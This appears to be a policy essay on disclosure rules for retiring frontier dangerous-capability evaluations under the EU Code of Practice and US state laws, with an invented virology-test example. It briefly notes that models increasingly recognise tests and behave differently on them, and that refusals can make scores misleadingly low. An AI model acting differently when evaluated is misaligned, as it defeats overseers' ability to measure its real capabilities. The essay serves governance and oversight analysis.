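# Disclosure and review rules for retiring frontier safety evaluations

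## What does it mean to retire a safety evaluation, and what can a reader no longer see?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a biological weapons programme or a cyberattack. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. They resemble the benchmarks that developers use to advertise their models, but a high score means the model could be more dangerous. Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when making decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

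Outsiders learn the results from a few kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's public report on the tests and safety decisions for one release. A framework is the developer's standing policy. It states which risks the developer tests for, the capability levels (thresholds) at which it promises stronger safeguards, and how it will respond. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also give a safety report, called a Model Report, to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. The public may see only a summary of this report.

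A developer retires a safety evaluation when it stops using the test as evidence about a risk, whether or not another test replaces it. This happens when models become too capable for the test to be informative, or when someone finds a fault in it. A reader who compares the new system card with the old one will then find the test missing. Rules on safety reporting mostly concern the tests a developer ran, and it is much less clear what a developer must disclose about which test it stopped running, why it stopped, and what replaced the test.

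### From a score to a release decision

A test score is evidence about safety only once the developer has connected it to a harm. To do this, the developer describes a scenario in which someone uses the model to do serious damage, identifies the steps that person would find hard, and writes tasks that stand in for those steps. It then tests the model on these tasks and compares the score with a threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies this method to cyberattacks, also requires the developer to explain why the measurement is enough to show that the model cannot do the tasks.

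The biology part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows this route for a scenario in which a novice uses the model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI assumes that a main obstacle for the novice is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how of troubleshooting failed experiments, and it runs four tests of that skill. One test has 322 virology questions. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and their 78th percentile was 30.8%, so OpenAI set its threshold at 31%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. The model passed the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as having "High" capability and keep the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said that laboratory studies with human participants might yet change it.

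A test must meet more conditions to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous than to show the opposite. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the conditions for such an inability argument. The tasks must be ones that any model capable of the harm could do. The model must fail them even after the developer trains it specifically to succeed, and that training, known as elicitation, must be good enough to draw out what the model can really do. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use. The people who thought up the harmful strategies must be about as inventive as real attackers. If any of these conditions fails, a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe. Refusals alone can make a score misleadingly low. On another of its biology tests, OpenAI recorded 63.33% for Astra, below the 80% threshold, but 90.00% when it counted every refusal as a correct answer.

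### Why a pass ends the use of a rule-out test

In a rule-out test, a model's failure counts as evidence that it is below a threshold. Developers deliberately make these tests easier than causing the real harm. Answering multiple-choice questions about growing a virus is easier than growing one, so a model that cannot answer the questions very probably cannot guide anyone through the work. But a model that answers them all may still be no help in a laboratory. Luca Righetti's 2024 essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this asymmetry a "weird one-directionality".

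*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives a numerical example of this asymmetry. A score below 60%, the level that science undergraduates reach, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, and further testing is needed.

Once one model has passed a test for a dangerous ability, successors that are at least as able will pass it too, so the test can no longer rule out the danger. The developer can write a harder test, which may rule it out for another generation or two of models. Or it can concede that the model has the ability and argue that its safeguards will keep people from misusing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments would rest on inability and that later ones could not, because models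 would eventually cross the capability thresholds. When a developer switches from one argument to the other, the missing test may be the only sign a reader can see.

A model can pass a test's rule-out line without saturating the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling and too close together to distinguish statistically. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. If a model scores 60% on a test with a rule-out line of 50%, the test can no longer rule anything out for that model, but it still has plenty of room to distinguish the model from stronger ones. "Saturated" is therefore an incomplete reason for dropping a safety test, because it leaves out what the developer concluded when the model passed the line.

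### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer gives its models a 100-question virology test with a rule-out line of 50%. Model 1 scores 31%, Model 2 scores 46%, Model 3 scores 88% and Model 4 scores 90%. The system card for Model 5 omits the virology test and reports a new protocol-planning task instead. Model 5 scores 22% on the new task, and the developer states no rule-out line for it.

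The scores for Models 1 and 2 look reassuring. Model 1 is well below the line. Model 2 is also below it, but the margin is thin for a test of only 100 questions, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score 46 or lower about a quarter of the time. Model 3's score no longer supports a rule-out, and the test was dropped two releases later. The card for Model 3 is therefore the place to look for an explanation.

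The test cannot reliably distinguish Model 3 from Model 4. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error of the difference between two scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ on *n* questions as √(*s*₁(1−*s*₁)/*n* + *s*₂(1−*s*₂)/*n*). For scores of 0.90 and 0.88 on 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the models would have to differ by nearly 9 points to be distinguished with 95% confidence. (By default, the formula reduces *n*, which would widen the margin further.) Even a perfect model might not score 100%, since some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

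The 22% and the 90% come from different tests, so the lower score does not show a decline. When OpenAI rebuilt a set of hacking challenges in 2025, models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). A score of 22% is not necessarily low, either. Virologists averaged 22.1% on OpenAI's real virology test, so a model with the same score there would have been on a par with the average expert. The reader needs a threshold or a human score to interpret Model 5's 22%, and a Model 4 score on the same task, which an overlap run would supply, to tell whether Model 5 is better or worse than its predecessor.

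The last published virology result was far above the threshold, and nothing in the new card shows that any model has fallen below it. Unless Model 5 is a smaller or weaker model, a reader can reasonably presume that the developer still cannot rule the ability out.

### Seven events behind one missing row

How much more a reader can infer depends on why the row is missing. At least seven different events would leave the same gap in the card for Model 5.

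| What happened to the virology test | How to read the card for Model 5 |
|---|---|
| The developer retired it as saturated | Model 5 would probably score near 90%. The rule-out is still lost, and the case for release needs other support. |
| The developer replaced it with a harder test | The 22% may be the new rule-out evidence, once the developer states a line and defends it. |
| The developer withdrew it as flawed or contaminated | The four old scores are themselves in doubt, including the two that once reassured people. |
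| The developer no longer needs it, because it treats the threshold as crossed | The 22% hardly matters for this threshold. The safeguards do, and the new task may belong to a higher threshold. |
| The developer skipped it, because it had already cleared a more capable model | The evidence lies in the other model's results and in the grounds for ranking Model 5 below it. |
| The developer ran it and did not report it | A score exists that the reader cannot see, and the 22% may be a favourable selection. |
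| The developer moved it to another document | The evidence may be unchanged. The reader has to find the document and check that it covers Model 5. |

Unlike other kinds of retirement, a withdrawal casts doubt on past results. Contamination lets a model score well without the ability being tested, because it saw the questions in training or, as OpenAI describes for models with web access, can look up the answers. If that inflated the scores of Models 3 and 4, they may never really have crossed the line. Other faults lower scores, in which case the 31% and 46% were falsely reassuring. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that any notice of a withdrawn test explain how to interpret its past results.

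Treating a threshold as crossed saves the effort of running a test whose result would no longer change any decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives general notice that, where a model surpasses a threshold and the mitigations are already in place, Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether the model crossed it. Outsiders can then no longer see how far past the threshold the models have gone, which bears on how strong the safeguards need to be.

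Developers can also reasonably rely on comparison with a stronger model, within limits. Anthropic reserves the option to skip laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a task, for models that do not push the frontier. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. Such an inference depends on ranking the models correctly on the relevant skill, because a model can be weaker overall but stronger at that skill. And if the developer released the stronger model only with tight safeguards, its clearance does not carry over to a weaker model with looser ones.

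Moving a test between documents is the most harmless of the seven and perhaps the easiest to misread. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but puts its overall risk assessment in separate reports that cover all its models and appear on a different schedule. A reader could therefore think a test missing from the card was retired when it had only moved to a risk report. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a test can stay in the card after it has stopped counting toward the assessment. For example, Anthropic published one score from a test of automated influence campaigns but classed it as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated.

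### Good reasons for dropping a test, and the worry

Most retirements have ordinary explanations. San Joaquin and colleagues give seven grounds for dropping a benchmark: saturation, leaked questions, unbalanced data, wrong answers in the key, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and terms whose meaning has changed. They cite a finding that 57% of the examined questions in the virology part of MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, contained errors. Some of these faults call for repair rather than retirement, since the developer can correct the key or remove the leaked questions and keep the rest. Assumptions can also stop holding as models change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them. A low score from a model that recognises the test is poor evidence of inability.

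Keeping a worn-out test takes up staff time before a release and fills the card with figures that look like evidence. But a saturated test can still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an attempt to recover information from the transcripts of such tests, the full records of what models did. Judges who compared transcripts in pairs predicted performance on harder tasks better than the saturated scores did. The method is not yet dependable, because it systematically underestimated the reasoning models that arrived in early 2025. Saturation is also a result in itself when a test is valid, since Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores near the ceiling may then mean that models have mastered the task. Developers should move on to a harder test if the skill is one they advertise, but if the skill is dangerous, mastery is what the test was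 meant to detect.

The worry that results will disappear comes from developers' incentives. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that AI companies have little reason to drop benchmarks that make their models look good. Companies do have a reason to drop dangerous capability evaluations, because a high score can oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. McCaslin and colleagues collect examples of selective reporting, including developers who published results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes the underlying model look less dangerous. They also cite the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

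The record can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a developer replaces each test once its models pass it, always with one they still fail. Each replacement is defensible, because the old test had stopped ruling anything out. But every card in the series will show a low score, however capable the models become. The only protection is for the developer to account for each pass when it happens, either by adopting the safeguards that passing was meant to trigger or by explaining why passing turned out to mean less than the developer had thought.

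That account matters more as the remaining evidence becomes less objective. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored evaluations. This left Anthropic with noisy performance trends and its staff's reports of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it called inherently subjective. An outsider can compare a score of 46% with a threshold of 50%, but has no comparable way to check employees' impressions.

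## Does the EU Code of Practice require developers to explain a dropped evaluation?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has no rule about retired evaluations, but it commits signatories to justify each release to the AI Office, hand over every relevant test result, and log changes to reports already on file. One can argue from these duties that a developer owes the AI Office an explanation when it drops a test. The argument is strong if the test is found to be faulty and the developer had relied on it to justify releasing a model that is still on the market. It is much weaker if the test has become too easy for current models and the developer leaves it out of the report on its next model. In both cases, the public can expect to be told very little.

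### What a company takes on by signing

The Code helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 53 of the Act places documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Code addresses dangerous capability evaluations in its Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the Article 55 duties. Independent experts drafted the chapter and assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reprinted in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

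Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Other companies may show compliance by other appropriate methods, the Future of Life Institute notes in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the chapter's official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that even full adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that ignores one of the Code's numbered measures has therefore not necessarily broken the law, but it may have to show in some other way that it met Article 55.

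The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the measures discussed below. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so those measures do not bind them.

The Code's text dates from 10 July 2025, and the Commission's page still offered that version in September 2026. A regulation published on 24 July 2026 has since amended the AI Act, and the law firm Abreu Advogados summarises it in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the Commission now facilitates codes of practice and assesses whether they are adequate, with further common rules only if a code falls short. These amendments concern the status of codes in general and do not change the wording of the Code's measures.

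The AI Office could still settle what the measures mean by issuing guidance, because signatories agree to read the chapter in accordance with it. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. Digital Magazin (2026) reported that the safety discussion at the taskforce's July 2026 meeting was about monitoring models after release and about "marginal risk" clauses, which developers use to justify releasing a riskier model because competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. The AI Office accepts this justification only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Its position does not concern retired tests, but a developer that drops a test because rival models already have the ability it measures would be making a similar argument.

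### The changelog for frameworks

Under Measure 1.3, a signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. If a developer removes a named test from its framework, it must therefore explain the removal in the changelog. Measure 1.4 requires the signatory to give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of final internal approval.

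But few developers need to name their tests in the framework, because Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces risk. A developer can commit to "automated tests of biological knowledge" without naming a particular set of virology questions, and can then replace that set with another without changing the framework.

Thresholds are a partial exception. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and the other risks that the Code lists by name, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers", the Code's term for thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. A developer that defines a tier as, for example, a score above 50% on its virology test cannot retire the test without rewriting the tier, which requires a changelog entry. If it instead defines the tier as "able to give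 a novice expert-level help", it can change its tests freely as long as it has some way to measure that ability. The changelog duty therefore falls most heavily on developers that define their tiers most specifically, which discourages them from being specific.

Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and record any failure to follow them, with the reasons. A developer that skipped a test promised in its framework would have to write down why. But Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office might have to ask for the assessment.

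### What the report on a new model must contain

Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 3.2 requires the tests behind it to be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Appendix 3 adds that tests must be valid and reproducible. A saturated test of a dangerous ability is hard to call state of the art, and a test whose questions have leaked into training data does not meet the glossary's standard of validity. Developers therefore have reason to retire such tests, but Measure 3.2 does not require them to announce it. According to the chapter's first recital, a less advanced method is enough if it conclusively rules out a risk, so a developer might still use an old virology test on a small model that does badly on it.

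Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe the new model's capabilities and how they differ from those of its other models on the market, but not to compare the tests used. The developer would struggle to compare the models' virology capabilities if no single test had been run on both the old model and the new one. But the description need only be high-level, so "somewhat stronger in biology" might be enough.

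Measure 7.2 requires more. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For a rule-out test, one such condition could be that better prompting raises the model's score above the test's threshold. The justification must also cover the safety margin, which is the developer's allowance for error. Samwald and colleagues list the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things the margin must take into account. A developer that has just withdrawn a misleading test has evidence about that accuracy, and a full account of its margin would include it.

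Point (1)(e) of Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all results of evaluations relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with descriptions of the tasks, scoring and elicitation. A signatory therefore may not run a relevant test and withhold the score from the AI Office, which rules out one of the seven explanations for a missing row in the report. But if the developer did not run the test on the new model, there is no score to report.

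The predecessor's score might still count as a relevant result. The wording covers evaluations relevant to understanding the model's risks but does not explicitly require them to be evaluations *of* that model, and a predecessor's 90% on a virology test helps to show what its successor can do. However, the same point requires a description of how "the model" was elicited, which suggests the drafters had tests of the new model in mind. Point (1)(e) also requires a comparison of scores across "model versions", but the glossary defines these as variants of one model, for example with different tools or safeguards. A developer may therefore have to compare scores if it releases an upgrade as a new version, but not if it calls the upgrade a new model.

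Point (1)(f) requires developers to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let the AI Office check, for instance, whether a model failed a task or refused to attempt it. But if a model succeeds on 22% of its attempts, five random samples will include no successes about 29% of the time (0.78⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must provide, without being asked, any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. None of these requirements produces information about a test that the developer has stopped running.

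### When a developer must reopen an earlier report

Measure 7.6 is the closest the Code comes to a rule on retired tests. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for the model "has been materially undermined". The listed examples include a development that materially undermines the tests' external validity (how well they predict the model's behavior outside the test) and a material improvement in the state of the art of testing. The updated report must include a changelog describing how and why the developer changed the report.

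The Code works well when a faulty test has hidden a danger. Suppose a developer released a model because it scored 46% on a virology test, below the threshold of 50%, and later found that errors in the answer key had marked correct answers as wrong. The model may actually belong above the threshold. The developer had justified the release on the grounds that the model lacked the ability, so it has to redo the affected parts of the risk assessment, update the report and explain the change. The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days of its approval. If the fault had instead inflated the scores of a model that the developer already treated as dangerous, the justification would rest on safeguards and would still hold, so the Code would not necessarily require an explanation.

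Under the example about better testing methods, a developer that replaces an old test because the new one is materially better arguably has grounds to update its reports on models already on the market. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment in that situation, except for any earlier parts that are still appropriate. The developer might then have to run the new test on the old model, which would produce the overlap run that readers need. To avoid this, the developer could call the new test a modest improvement or argue that the old model's justification never depended on the old test.

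Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months and include a changelog with each update. These routine updates are not required if the model has not changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable one within a month. A developer that does not change its current model before moving on to the next may never file a routine update.

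The larger limit is that the Code requires a changelog only when a report is updated. Developers usually change their tests between models, and the first report on a new model is not an update. A developer might still have to include a changelog if it added the new model to an existing joint report, because it would be updating that report. The Code allows joint reports when the assessment of one model cannot be understood without the others, but does not require them.

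### Records on request and summaries for the public

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. They must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment, and of their reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art method if they rely on it to meet the Code. Dropping a test that was used to rule out a biological threat is surely a key decision, though dropping one of forty automated question sets may not be.

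These records are the most likely place to find an explanation, but they have gaps. The developer must give reasons for the method it chose, so it could explain at length why a protocol-planning task is a good test and never mention the virology test that the task replaced. It is also unclear how long the record of a decision must be kept. The rule that documentation be kept for at least ten years after a model's release directly follows the list of formal documents, which includes the descriptions of evaluations. The requirement to keep track of key decisions comes later, in a separate paragraph that sets no retention period, so a cautious signatory would keep both kinds of record for ten years.

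Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Any necessary summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and of the safeguards. Signatories may remove material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the developer makes the first judgement. A high-level summary can be accurate without naming any tests, even if an outside researcher could rightly argue that nobody can assess a risk without knowing why its main test was dropped.

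### Do these clauses add up to a duty?

The best argument that developers must explain a dropped evaluation rests on the opening words of Measure 7.3(1), which require signatories to describe the results of their risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". The list that follows begins with "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum, not a complete set. The reason for dropping a test can easily be relevant to understanding the remaining results, such as Model 5's 22% in the invented example, which means little on its own.

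The Code's approach to interpretation also supports this reading. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and they recognise that a purposive reading is particularly important because AI develops so fast. Under the narrow reading, a developer would, oddly, have to explain a revision to the report on an existing model but not its decision to drop the same test when launching a more capable model, which is the riskier event. Measure 7.5 also requires developers to use the report to tell the AI Office about material changes in the risk landscape that affect how risk assessment works. A model that defeats the best available rule-out test would seem to be such a change, although the Code's examples are mostly about new architectures and training techniques.

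The best argument against a duty to explain a dropped evaluation is that the Code explicitly requires explanations in other cases. Signatories must explain changes to a framework or a Model Report. They must also justify departing from a listed security measure, going without independent outside testing, and claiming that a model is as safe as an earlier one. The Code has no similar sentence about dropped tests, and in a text this careful, the omission looks deliberate. A recital on interpretation helps to settle what an existing commitment means, but it is a weak basis for a new one. The Commission also offers signatories legal certainty in return for signing, which they would not have if general clauses could be combined to create new duties.

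The Code also excuses some repetition. Under Measure 1.2, signatories need not duplicate parts of a model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate", and a recital on proportionality makes the same point more broadly. A developer could argue that it already knows the answer to the virology question and has no reason to ask again. But Measure 1.2 covers only earlier assessments of the same model, so for a new model the developer has to rely on the recital. A developer that makes this argument is also relying on the old result, so it must include that result, such as a 90% score, in its justification.

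On balance, the text supports a duty to account for the evidence but no general duty to explain why a signatory stopped running a test. The signatory's case for release has to be sound without the retired test. It also has to address any old results that count against it, because a justification that ignores them is not detailed. The exception is a test whose failure undermines the case for a model already on the market, because Measure 7.6 then requires an update with reasons.

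A developer could write that earlier models scored about 90% on virology questions, that it therefore assumes the new model knows as much, and that its safeguards are adequate for a model with that knowledge. The AI Office would then have the evidence it needs about the risk, but it would not know whether the developer dropped the questions because they were saturated, because they were faulty, or because a new score would have been awkward.

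### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 reduces the requirements for models that pose no more risk than one the developer has already assessed. Siméon Campos, in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, described it as "a pretty broad ranging clause" that helps keep the Code focused on the frontier. A model that qualifies for every identified risk is exempt from the six-monthly updates and needs no public summary of its Model Report. Independent evaluators don't have to test a model for the risks on which it qualifies, but the Code does not expressly excuse the developer from running its own tests.

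Under the shortcut, the developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must either have been released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full process, with acceptable risks and a report on file at the AI Office. The developer must know it well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm. It must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference between the models, such as in their safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. It may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but it must allow for uncertainty with a wide enough safety margin.

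Saturation weakens the comparison of scores. If the reference model and a much stronger successor both score 90% on a 100-question test because the remaining answers in the key are wrong, the successor meets the condition on that test. The condition is therefore easier to meet on benchmarks that are worse at distinguishing models. Chance also obscures differences between models. As the invented example showed, scores this high on 100 questions must differ by 8 or 9 points to tell the models apart, and detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 1,700 questions. A developer that takes the words "state-of-the-art" and "negligible" seriously should not use a saturated 100-question test for this purpose.

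If the developer has retired the benchmark, the comparison needs a new one. The reference model has no score on the new benchmark, so the developer has to run it on both models. This is the only place where the Code in effect requires an overlap run. The developer must also justify in the Model Report how the model meets each criterion, so the AI Office will see the comparison.

The choice of benchmarks remains a weak point. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every benchmark, so one clearly higher score can disqualify it from the shortcut, and removing that benchmark makes it eligible again. The official text limits this only through the word "relevant" and the general rules on test quality. The Future of Life Institute's online copy and one published by a vice-chair of the drafting group (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*) require benchmarks of both general capabilities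 and capabilities specific to the risk, so a developer could not compare two models on general knowledge alone and declare the biological risk unchanged. However, the official PDF lacks that wording, and Zacherl tells readers to treat the PDF as authoritative.

Withdrawing a faulty test can also disqualify the reference model. If the developer relied on that test to clear the reference model, it may now have reason to doubt that the model's risks are acceptable, in which case the model loses its reference status. For every model that depended on the comparison, including any that never took the withdrawn test, the developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

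### The virology example under the Code

Suppose the developer in the invented example has signed the Code and filed a Model Report for each of its five models. It retired the virology test after Model 4 scored 90% on it. Model 5 scored 22% on the new protocol-planning task.

The AI Office has much more information than a reader of the system cards. Its files already contain the scores of 88% and 90%, with a description of the test and at least five samples from each run. The report on Model 5 adds the 22% score, the method behind it, any human score available for comparison, and at least five samples. The invented system card stated no threshold for the new task, but the developer must still have a measurable tier for biological risk that Model 5 has not reached, and its Model Report must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer needs more time and the AI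 Office considers it to be acting in good faith, it can send that justification first and the full results up to 15 business days later.

An official who compares the reports on Models 4 and 5 will notice that the virology test is gone. The developer need not mention the removal in the new report, and need not include a score for Model 4 on the new task unless it claims that Model 5 is similarly safe. To learn the reason for the removal, the official would have to ask for the developer's records of key decisions, which may not explain it if the developer did not consider it a key decision.

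What the developer owes the AI Office depends on why the test is missing.

| Why the virology test is missing | What the developer owes the AI Office |
|---|---|
| It was saturated | A justification for Model 5 that holds up without the test. The reason for dropping it, on request, if this was a key decision. |
| A harder test replaced it | Full results and samples from the new test. The reasons for choosing the new method, on request. |
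| It was flawed or contaminated | Updated reports, with changelogs, on any marketed model whose justification depended on it. |
| The developer treats the threshold as crossed | An account of the safeguards and why they are adequate, and a higher tier that Model 5 has not reached. |
| A more capable model was already cleared | If the developer uses the Appendix 2 shortcut, benchmark scores for both models and a justification of the comparison. |
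| The developer ran it and kept the score back | The score, if it is relevant to the risk. Leaving it out breaches Measure 7.3. |
| The results are in another document | The results, or a reference to a document that the AI Office already has. |

The public would receive far less. If the developer considers a summary necessary, it could write that it tested Model 5 for biological risk, found the risk acceptable, and uses filters and account checks to prevent misuse. This summary would arguably meet Measure 10.2 without including any of the four virology scores or any result from the new task. If the developer publishes more detail in its system card, it does so for some reason other than the Code.

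## Do US state laws or developers' own frameworks require an explanation?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on safety reporting by developers of the most advanced models. None of these laws has a rule about dropped tests, but each requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it, and publicly justify any material change to it. A developer that names a test in its framework may therefore have to explain why it dropped the test. If the framework names only the capability that the test measured, the developer can usually change tests without telling anyone. Since the developer writes the framework, it largely decides in advance how much it will have to explain.

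### What the laws require a developer to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its rules on public documents are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. Many of the Illinois law's duties start later, according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The New York and Illinois laws repeat much of California's text word for word. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

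The laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A virology test clearly bears on this definition, but a test of how well a model persuades voters probably does not.

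Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include how it defines thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them, how it reviews those assessments before release, how it uses outside evaluators, and what prompts it to update the framework. The ten subjects do not include a list of tests. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

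New York's wording is stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A regulator could argue that describing in detail how a threshold is assessed requires identifying the tests. A developer could answer that it has given enough detail by describing who designs its tests, how hard it tries to elicit dangerous abilities and how large a safety margin it allows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

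The other main document is the release report, which a large developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card containing this information is enough. The requirement covers assessments of the new model conducted "pursuant to" the framework, so it doesn't cover a test the developer no longer runs. Even for a test it did run, the developer needs to publish only a summary, and "our biological evaluations support the current safeguards" might qualify. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the AI Office receives all the relevant results.

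| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks |
| Framework | Describes how the developer approaches ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it handles them | As in California |
| Release report | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
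| Material change to the framework | New version and a justification, both public, within 30 days | As in California | As in California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

Illinois's machine-readable summaries could help outsiders notice a missing test, since a computer could compare one release with the next. But they may give the state little information in 2027, because the rule on release reports takes effect a year before Illinois requires the framework under which the reported assessments are made. Developers that already have a framework for California can use that one.

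Large developers must also send the states, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A state official comparing successive summaries might notice that a test had disappeared. New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from their public records laws, so an outside researcher could not make the same comparison.

### When a change to the framework needs a reason

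Under all three laws, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is more open than the EU arrangement, in which the changelog for a framework goes to the AI Office. However, SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and neither do the New York and Illinois laws. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether a change is important enough to report.

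A sensible reading is that a change is material if it could alter a decision about a model. If the framework in the invented example contained the virology test and its 50% line, removing them would change how the developer decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards, so the change would be hard to call immaterial. Deleting one of forty question sets from an appendix would be easier to defend as immaterial.

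The laws also don't specify what a justification must contain. "We have replaced this evaluation with a more informative one" is a justification of sorts, though it omits the old scores and doesn't explain why the old test had stopped being informative. The deadline would also allow a developer to remove the virology test from its framework, release Model 5 a week later and publish its justification three weeks after that, when many people would already be using the model.

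### One clause worked through

The wording of a single clause can affect whether a developer must update its policy when it replaces a test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified placeholder tasks for testing whether models could act autonomously. It also set a more general standard of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic later tested its models on different tasks without changing the policy. In October 2024, when it reviewed the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed the switch on the web page where it logs changes to the policy. It acknowledged that the old text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a policy update, but argued that the new tasks were a stronger test of the same two-to-eight-hour standard.

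No state law applied at the time. If the same clause were in a framework under SB 53 today, Anthropic would have to choose whether to edit it or leave it as is.

Editing the clause may count as a material change. The tasks were the means of assessing a threshold, which is one of the ten subjects a framework must cover, so replacing them looks material. But the word "placeholder" implied that they would be replaced, and the standard they stood for had not changed. A careful lawyer would probably advise publishing a short justification, because it takes little effort and removes the doubt.

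If Anthropic left the clause unchanged but ran other tasks, it would not have modified its framework and so would not have to justify a change. But it might have failed to comply with the framework, which is itself a violation. If Anthropic also stated in its system card that it had assessed the model as the framework required, that could be a further violation.

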